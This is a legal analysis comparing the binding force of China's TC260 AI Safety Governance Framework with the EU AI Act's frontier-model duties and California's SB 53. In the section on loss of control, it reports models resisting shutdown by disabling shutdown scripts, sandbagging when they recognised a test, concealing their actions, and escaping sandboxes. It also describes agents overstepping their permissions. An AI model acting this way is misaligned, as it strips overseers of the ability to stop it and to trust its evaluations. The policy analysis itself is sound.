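# The legal force of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, compared with binding frontier AI duties in the EU and California

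## What makes a rule binding in China, the EU and California

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese document on the dangers of artificial intelligence and ways to manage them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts China's standards for cybersecurity and AI safety, published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The current version, 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). In the 2025 version, the drafters addressed the possibility that humans lose control of advanced AI and recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call that version "not a binding regulatory document", so ignoring its advice is not in itself illegal.

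The European Union and California both have laws that address the risk of humans losing control of AI. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among them. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to do so up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

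The EU and California texts are binding, while China's framework is advisory. But Chinese regulators can apply the same advice to developers through other instruments, and a fine set out in law may never be imposed.

### Three senses of "binding"

People who call a rule binding can mean that it is valid, meaning that the law recognises it as a source of duty and a company that disregards it breaks the law. They can also mean that it is enforceable, because an authority has the power and staff to act against that company. Or they can mean that it works, because it leads developers to test, publish or withhold something they otherwise would not have.

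The EU's AI Act shows that a rule can be legally binding before the regulator can enforce it. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Developers seem to have changed their conduct before enforcement began. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most of the relevant developers signed and are implementing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and that Commission staff held technical talks with them about their risk assessments. However, this is a regulator's account of its own success, and companies that expected fines in 2026 had good reason to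 start early, so it does not show that developers would have done the same if they had expected no enforcement.

### The ranks of Chinese norms

In China, the legal force of an official text depends on who issued it and by what procedure. Titles are a poor guide, since the 2023 "interim measures" on generative AI services are a ministry rule, while the 2025 "measures" on labelling AI-generated content, which four agencies issued by notice, rank lower. Two statutes settle most questions of legal force. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers who may make law, and its *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) covers who may create non-criminal punishments.

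| Rank | Issuer | AI example | Can it create duties for companies? | Can it create penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since January 2026 | Yes | Yes, of every kind |
| State Council regulation | State Council, by order of the Premier | Network data security regulations, in force since 2025, which cover AI training data | Yes, within the limits of statutes | Yes, except loss of personal freedom |
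| Ministry rule | Ministries and similar agencies, by order of their head | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Only with grounds in a higher text | Warnings, public criticism and capped fines; beyond that, only details of penalties in higher law |
| Administrative normative document | Any administrative body | Financial regulator's guiding opinions on AI in banking and insurance (2026) | Not without a basis in higher law | No |
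| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Labelling method for AI-generated content (2025) | Yes, through the Standardization Law | No; penalties come from statutes |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) | No, unless another rule makes it count | No |
| Committee technical document | TC260 | The Framework | No | No |
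| Party document | Communist Party bodies | 2024 Central Committee decision calling for an AI safety supervision system | Not under the Legislation Law | No |

Under Article 77 of the Legislation Law, a State Council regulation requires an order signed by the Premier. The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025, which CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes as promoting the adoption of AI across society, were issued without such an order. They are therefore a policy document, even though they come from China's highest administrative body.

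Most of China's AI-specific law consists of ministry rules, which are limited in two ways. Article 91 of the Legislation Law forbids a ministry to add to anyone's obligations unless a statute, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, gives it grounds. Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law limits the penalties a ministry can set. Where higher law already provides penalties, a ministry may only fill in the details. Where no statute or regulation covers the matter, it may create warnings, circulated criticism and fines up to a ceiling set by the State Council. A 2021 State Council notice set that ceiling at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) in ordinary cases and 200,000 yuan where a breach has harmed life, health or financial security.

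The generative AI measures follow this pattern closely. For most breaches, they refer to penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where none applies, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the fault. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Suspension is hard to reconcile with Article 13, which allows ministry rules to set no penalty beyond fines, unless suspension counts as a corrective order rather than a penalty.

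Under Article 16 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, only statutes, regulations and rules may create administrative penalties, so a document that ranks below ministry rules cannot. Article 38 makes a penalty without a basis invalid.

Administrative normative documents are the hardest to classify. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所, records one example, the guiding opinions on AI that the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued for banks and insurers in June 2026. In a 2018 notice, the State Council's General Office described such documents as having general binding force but barred agencies from using them to create penalties or to add unlawfully to anyone's obligations. Courts also treat them with caution. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, courts decide cases on the basis of statutes and regulations and "refer to" ministry rules. A plaintiff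 who contests an official decision can also challenge the normative document behind it, and the court can refuse to rely on that document if it finds it unlawful.

The Framework ranks lower still. China Daily (2024) reported that TC260 described the first version as technical guidance. The official notice on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of the committee. Yet the language can sound like law. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies bear the main responsibility under version 3.0 and must build safety requirements into every stage from design to withdrawal.

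If TC260 wrote into the next version of the Framework that any developer releasing a model without a circuit breaker must pay a million yuan, the sentence would have no legal effect. An official who fined a company under it would have no legal basis for the penalty, and the company could contest the fine through administrative review or in court. The National People's Congress could make the requirement binding by putting it in a statute, or the State Council could do so in a regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, data and generative AI, could also try a ministry rule. That rule would need a basis in a higher-ranking legal text, and a million yuan would be far above the ceiling for fines set by ministry rules unless that text already provided for a fine of this size.

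Party documents are outside this hierarchy. The Legislation Law does not include them among the forms of legislation it governs, although its Article 3 places all legislation under the Party's leadership. The 2024 decision in the table gives companies no duty that a regulator could fine them for breaching. It is addressed to the officials who write rules that create such duties.

### The CAC and TC260

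The CAC is partly a Party body. It shares its staff with the office of the Party's central commission on cyberspace, and officials use either name, depending on the occasion. Xinhua's notice on Framework 3.0 lists the CAC's data and technical support centre among the drafters, using the CAC's state title (国家互联网信息办公室). Three days later, CNR quoted an official of the same centre using the Party title (中央网信办).

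In practice, the CAC has made ministry rules for years. It issued the generative AI measures with six other departments in 2023, and regulators apply them as ministry rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the revision of the Legislation Law, discusses a close parallel to the CAC, the State Cryptography Administration. The Administration is a Party entity with only a nominal state identity, and it received rulemaking power from a statute. The 2023 revision recognised that route by adding "bodies prescribed by law" to Article 91.

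TC260 has no comparable power. Its formal parent is the Standardization Administration of China, according to the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), but Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organisation under the CAC, which directs its work on AI. According to the official notices, versions 2.0 and 3.0 were drafted under CAC guidance.

The companies that would have to follow the advice help write it. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgments of version 2.0. They also helped draft TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI, along with Xiaomi, Ant Group and the CAC's technical centre. A Chinese developer therefore has reasons to heed the committee that are unrelated to the Legislation Law. It needs the CAC's approval before it can offer a generative AI service to the public, and the CAC backs the guidance.

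### The AI Act and the AI Office

The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, adopt EU regulations together. A regulation applies in every member state without national laws to implement it, as EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for workplace safety, notes of the AI Act. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's choice of a regulation with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission has exclusive enforcement powers for general-purpose models and must entrust the work to its AI Office.

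The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk and even have a model withdrawn from the EU market. However, the Commission says it prefers to start with compliance talks and use its formal powers only when talks are not enough. Limited staff may affect enforcement as much as this preference does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36 just before the powers took effect.

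### SB 53 and the Attorney General

A bill becomes a California statute when both houses of the state legislature pass it and the governor signs it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It legally binds the companies within its scope, but it ranks below the US Constitution and federal law, so Congress could override it.

To enforce California's frontier AI law, the state's Attorney General must sue the developer and persuade a judge to order a civil penalty. In the EU, the European Commission decides on a fine itself, and the company can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to review it. Developers covered by the California law report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not impose penalties.

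### Frontier models, disclosure duties and substantive duties

Both laws identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its top category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. California's threshold is 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore normally fall under Article 55 but not SB 53. The CAC's procedure for generative AI services has no such threshold; it depends on whether a company offers a service to the Chinese public.

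The two laws also impose different kinds of duty. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework is a disclosure duty, meaning that a developer must publish or report what it does about a risk but doesn't have to reach a set level of safety. It can comply with modest precautions, so long as it describes them truthfully and follows them. A substantive duty requires a company to assess and reduce the risk itself, and a regulator can judge whether the company has done enough. The clearest case is the EU obligation to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

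The institute's own guide to enforcement uses "substantive" more broadly, to include the AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of training content, and keeps "procedural" for a company's dealings with the regulator. But that requirement is a disclosure duty, because a developer can meet it without changing its model.

Much of the Framework's advice is substantive. Version 2.0 recommends, for example, that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. SB 53 contains no instruction that specific, but it is the only one of the two that a court can enforce.

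## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 publishes the Framework during China Cybersecurity Week, a campaign that the CAC holds every September. The first version was largely a list of risks with general advice. Two years later, version 3.0 described AI models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts and hidden their abilities from testers. The advice had become longer and more specific, but its legal status was the same.

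### Authors and stated purpose

| Version | Released | Who organised the drafting | Purpose the drafters gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024, Guangzhou | TC260 | To implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus on AI safety |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025, Kunming | CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre | To keep up with a year of rapid technical change, refine the risk classes and explore risk grading |
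| 3.0 | 14 September 2026, Jinan | TC260, with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre and others | To build "practical consensus" on preventing and managing AI risks |

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a set of principles for international cooperation that China announced in October 2023. In the introduction to version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 said it hoped to coordinate the efforts of governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes, among others.

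CNCERT/CC, which led the drafting of version 2.0, coordinates China's response to cyberattacks. Sheehan and Singer describe it, like TC260, as an organisation under the CAC. The official notice on version 3.0, which Xinhua carried, does not list CNCERT/CC among the drafters. The CAC guided the second and third versions, and Geopolitechs writes that it "orchestrated" the release of the first.

State media sometimes attribute the framework to the Chinese government rather than to TC260. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, wrote that the government had drafted version 2.0 with research organisations and companies. The editor's note to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the government issued version 3.0, but that version's title page names only TC260. The attribution matters because TC260, unlike the State Council,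 cannot create duties for companies.

### The structure of the Framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, has 48 pages in Chinese, followed by a full English version. Its five opening principles are that regulators should leave room for innovation, match their measures to the level of risk, combine technical and managerial tools, cooperate with other countries and keep AI under human control.

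The drafters then sort risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself. Examples are models that make things up, poisoned training data and faulty chips.
- Application risks arise when people put AI to use or misuse it. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might exceed its permissions, or a robot might injure someone.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. The drafters include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

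The chapter on technical countermeasures uses the same three classes, so readers can find the advice for each risk. The next chapter, on governance measures, covers the broader design of the system, including testing capacity and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try new products under supervision. The last chapter gives safety guidelines for four stages: developing models, building and deploying applications, operating them and using them.

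This layout developed over the three versions. Version 1.0 had two classes of risk, although Geopolitechs describes three, and version 1.0 listed loss of control among the ethical risks of using AI. Version 2.0 made derivative risks a separate class. It also organised the guidelines by stage, whereas version 1.0 had separate advice for developers, service providers and users. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the version 2.0 guidelines.

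### Loss of control in the three versions

Version 1.0 of the framework described loss of control as a future danger, in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, credited the framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

The advice was much more modest than the description. The technical countermeasure was effective emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. Under a guideline, users in those sectors should not rely completely on AI decisions and should be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods. These measures would help a power company whose AI system had failed, but they would do little about a model copying itself across the internet. They included no specific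 duties for the company that trained the model.

In Version 2.0, the drafters added the principle of preventing loss of control and an appendix on trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer report that human control comes first in that appendix, where the drafters recommend that people keep "the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the drafters propose circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator stop a system at once. The guidelines for the development stage also include version rollback, which lets a developer return to an earlier version of its system if a new one causes problems.

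A circuit breaker works only if the model cannot interfere with it. Version 3.0 cites industry reports that some models, when users told them to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation. In further cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems. Version 3.0 does not name the models or their developers.

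These reports appear in the chapter's first group of risks, under the heading 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour that departs from expectations"), near the entry on models that make things up. The Framework therefore treats deception and resistance to shutdown as safety flaws in existing models. According to the Framework, such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and to trust the results of safety tests. Escape from human control in general is still listed as a derivative risk.

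The framework's response starts with the principle of preventing loss of control, which now calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A new appendix covers managing the risks of agents, and the appendix on trustworthy AI remains. In CNR's report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the text, said testers would keep changing the content and setting of their tests as the technology develops. Li said companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks.

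Changing the tests could also make them harder for a model to recognise, although Li's only stated reason was the pace of technical change. Much of this testing is not yet routine. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre, which helped draft version 3.0, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components.

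The guidelines in version 3.0 again follow a product's life cycle, from model development to everyday use. According to CNR's summary, the management measures aim to help companies detect, locate and deal with problems. Version 3.0 gives developers more guidance than the 2024 version, in which the closest equivalent was a guideline for their customers.

### Additions in version 2.0

Version 2.0 introduced five risk grades and calls for stricter safety measures at higher grades. A system's grade depends on where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A modest model that helps run a hospital could therefore rank above a more capable one that writes advertisements. The EU and California instead start from the computing power used to train a model.

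Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and note that its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it to their own field. A system's grade has no legal consequence until a regulator does so or TC260 turns the scheme into a standard.

Version 2.0 also expanded the passage on weapons. Version 1.0 already covered the danger that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 added that extremists might get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents while it answers. The framework's advice to keep sensitive data out of training would limit what a model learns, but it would not stop the model from finding the same information in an outside document.

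Version 2.0 also gave much more attention to open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Many leading Chinese developers release their models this way. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks. The drafters pointed out that a flaw in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" from open ones. As a countermeasure, they called for stronger assessment of how such flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and it does nothing to stop criminals who already have the weights.

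Sheehan and Singer also see a marked improvement in how the framework treats work. Version 1.0 referred only vaguely to changing views on employment, while version 2.0 describes a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer caution that political control over content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect the longer list of risks to change that.

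### Additions in version 3.0

Most of the new material in version 3.0 concerns agents. The framework describes agents that misuse their identity or permissions, misunderstand what a user wants, rely on tools that an attacker has tampered with, or store false information in memory. The appendix on managing these risks fills nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, about as many as the guidelines for all four stages together.

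In a related passage, the drafters write that an agent with a legitimate task may overstep its rules, form the intention to launch a cyberattack on its own and carry it out. They add that, in serious cases, this could cause large security incidents without warning. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Central Television that the focus on agents reflects a change in the technology since late 2025. Wen said models had gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and their actions online now had effects in the physical world.

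The preface also discusses self-improvement, the idea that AI could increasingly help make itself more capable. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning that AI "may show a self-accelerating trend". The Chinese wording is stronger. The drafters write that AI 已显现出 ("has already shown") such a trend, and that it remains uncertain whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

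The Framework now compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. Users can remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and its developer cannot repair every copy. A single company designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, and outsiders find them hard to inspect. This comparison gives Chinese developers a reason to keep their models open and gives regulators no clear reason to prefer either approach.

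The AI Safety Governance Framework calls for work to 积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则 ("actively study consensus rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks"). That sentence does not propose any rules or set a deadline for the study.

### Why the text does not bind companies

A Chinese rule that binds companies normally begins by naming the laws that authorise it. Article 1 of the 2023 measures on generative AI services, for example, cites laws including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. The preface to version 3.0 of the Framework mentions the CAC's guidance and the two earlier versions but cites no law. The table of contents has no chapter on penalties or entry into force, and the title page gives only the month of publication.

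The Framework also uses many verbs typical of a policy programme, such as 鼓励 ("encouraging") innovation and 加强 ("strengthening") the management of agents. It states that self-improvement 需要予以关注和警惕 ("needs attention and vigilance"), but a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had not been vigilant enough.

All three versions of the Framework also use firmer language, so the verbs alone do not settle whether it is binding. In version 3.0, the principle on loss of control ends with an instruction to 确保 ("ensure") that AI always remains under human control. The English text of the earlier versions often uses "should", whose usual Chinese equivalent, 应, marks requirements in Chinese standards. A company that claims to comply with a voluntary standard has to meet those requirements, but no company has to make that claim.

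The Framework's firmly worded sentences often do not specify who must carry them out. Version 2.0, for example, states: "A human control system should be established at critical stages of AI systems." It does not specify there whether the developer or its customer must build the system, which stages are critical, when the work must be finished or who will check it. Version 3.0 distinguishes between developers, service providers and users, and calls for each to have clear responsibilities. However, these categories are based only on role, so a start-up with one small model falls into the same category as a company with the country's most capable one.

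Version 1.0 recommended that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity had reached "a certain threshold", but gave no figure. The EU and California laws do give figures, so a developer can compare its training run with them to find out whether it is likely to be covered.

The best textual evidence that the Framework has binding force concerns open-source models. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of Wen's television interview, includes a question about the rules for downloading and using such models. The presenter said that version 3.0 明确了禁止性行为，划出了红线 ("specified prohibited acts and drew red lines"). A prohibition is stronger than a recommendation, but an official could punish a company for violating it only if a law forbade the same act.

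Earlier in the interview, the presenter had called version 3.0 a guiding document rather than mandatory law. According to the broadcaster's own account, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen agreed but called it a 标尺 ("yardstick") that regulators can use to measure companies. He advised companies to meet it first and said that doing so would earn users' trust. This is one scholar's expectation from the week of the release, and he gave no example of a regulator using the Framework this way. If regulators do, a company could get into trouble for not following the Framework, even though no law required it to.

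### Foreign and domestic audiences

Observers disagree about whether TC260 writes the Framework mainly for foreign governments or mainly for officials and companies in China. A passage on loss of control shows how China wants to be seen abroad if the audience is foreign, but may be an early draft of a rule if the audience is domestic.

Good evidence supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 linked the first version to a foreign policy initiative and has published all three versions in both Chinese and English. A CNCERT/CC official said that version 2.0 would help advance cooperation on AI safety under multilateral mechanisms, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the notice. Version 3.0 names the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes, as a platform for this cooperation. It also lists as a safety risk that 个别国家 ("certain countries") use export controls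 to cut off supplies of chips and software. That complaint is hard to explain as advice to Chinese developers, who can do little about foreign export controls except find other suppliers.

Foreign observers read the Framework partly as a diplomatic signal. AI Safety in China titled its September 2026 issue on version 3.0 "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". Thorbecke discusses the Framework alongside a proposal that the United States and China slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. But foreign interest is weak evidence of why the Framework was written.

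Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. They give three reasons:

- TC260 had already used version 1.0 to plan new technical standards, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in effect within about a year.
- The drafters call on Chinese regulators to adapt the risk grades to their own sectors.
- The CAC released the text at a domestic event. A week later, at the United Nations General Assembly, China presented a different AI initiative.

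The programme for the 2025 event supports the last point. According to Xinhua's *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025), its sub-forums included government system security and data compliance, which directly concern Chinese officials and companies. The agent appendix in version 3.0 also fits the domestic reading, since its nine pages on managing agents are more useful to engineers than to diplomats.

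The evidence for a domestic purpose is stronger because it includes what Chinese institutions did with the text after its release. The document can serve an international purpose too, and Sheehan and Singer think China also uses it abroad to lead by example. They find no sign that it is preparation for a specific international agreement.

### Yearly updates and new law

According to Geopolitechs, the CAC "has not rushed to issue new hard laws" since its rules on generative AI, and another reason for the yearly releases is that they let it keep its influence in the meantime. On this view, TC260's technical expertise helps the CAC shape how companies and officials think about AI without the political drawbacks of new legislation.

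The timing is consistent with this, since the first version of the Framework came out a year after the generative AI measures. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* suggested that the government might be in no hurry because officials had not made up their minds about AI safety, though it had risen on their agenda. The speaker cited version 2.0 as a sign of that rise. A committee can revise guidance every year while officials decide. Version 3.0 presents this flexibility as a strength and describes governance that keeps pace with the technology, 随行伴跑 ("running alongside" it).

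China has continued to make law alongside the Framework's guidance, adding the labelling measures and the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI after version 1.0. Geopolitechs describes that version as groundwork for more detailed rules. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the Framework's advice into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States has done with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary 2023 AI risk management framework.

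## Article 55 of the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers some of the same dangers as TC260's Framework, including loss of human control and help with making weapons. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how far risks must be reduced. Most of that detail comes from the Code of Practice, which companies don't have to sign.

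### The models covered

The duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

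A model can enter this category in two ways, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. It qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

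Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Article 52 gives the developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission once the model crosses the threshold or the developer knows that it will. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends.

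Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model does not present systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. The developer has to make that case, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. The Commission can also amend the threshold as the technology changes, without a new law.

### The four duties

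**Evaluation.** The developer must test the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, for instance by getting past its refusals. The standard rises as the state of the art advances, so tests that were adequate in 2025 may no longer be adequate if newer models can recognise when they are being tested.

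The developer's broadest duty is to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. Because the duty covers "possible" risks, a company cannot wait until someone suffers harm. It covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, a point that has become important in the Commission's first cases.

The developer must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 requires this "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law.

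The developer must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, partly to prevent theft of the model's weights. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards.

These duties add to those for every general-purpose model, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

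### The legal effect of the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, which came out in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's chairs call the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act.

Until a European harmonised standard is available, developers may rely on an approved code of practice to show that they meet their duties under Article 55. A developer that neither follows such a code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

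A harmonised standard would give developers stronger protection than the Code does. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that meets one has a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. Suppose a standard set out tests for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If a developer ran those tests as specified, the Commission would have to presume that it had met the evaluation duty, and anyone who disagreed would have to rebut that presumption. If the developer ran the same tests under the Code, it could present them as evidence of compliance, but the Commission could still find them insufficient.

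Signing the Code still has practical advantages. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that in its guidelines the Commission promises signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and must give more detail. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Framework gives Chinese developers no comparable way to prove that they obey a law.

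### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

A signatory begins by writing a developer's safety framework, the document in which it explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It must then examine four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
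- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company must also look for other systemic risks its model might present. For each risk, it works out how harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The Code generally calls for independent outside evaluators to take part, with exceptions for models that resemble one already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

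The company compares the results with risk tiers it set in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. Setting them early prevents a company from relaxing its limits just before a release. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, gives sample wording in its template *Safety Security Framework*. The template's unacceptable tier for cyber offence describes a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously and lacks adequate safeguards.

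According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code, signatories commit to then deciding "whether or not to proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model, based on whether its risks are acceptable. If testers found, for example, that a model could break into well-defended networks without help, a company using METR's wording could restrict access, add safeguards and test again, but it could not release the model until it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

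CSET points out that companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A cautious developer and a reckless one could therefore test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions, each following its own criteria. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits this freedom somewhat, because signatories recognise that adequate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

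The company sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report describes the model, the tests and safeguards, and why the company considers the risks acceptable. The public may never see it, because the Code requires the company to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53, by contrast, relies mainly on publication.

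The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". An initial report is due within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

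The European Commission's (2025) list of signatories in August 2025 included no major Chinese developer. Article 55 still applies to a Chinese company that offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU, and the company would have to explain its own method of compliance, as Meta must.

### The Commission's enforcement powers

The Commission can use each of its powers over general-purpose models only under certain conditions.

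| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test a model, with access to its source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a developer to reduce a risk | When an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
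| 93 | Restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled | When necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer | When it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, and a developer that refuses can face a fine. Before making a request, the Commission can start a structured dialogue. If the developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their conduct and avoid a formal finding against them.

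The 3% ceiling on fines applies to worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the higher limit of €15 million would apply. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for these failures.

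The extension until August 2027 for older models covers OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025 and which the Code's chairs named as an example of a systemic-risk model. It does not cover the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026.

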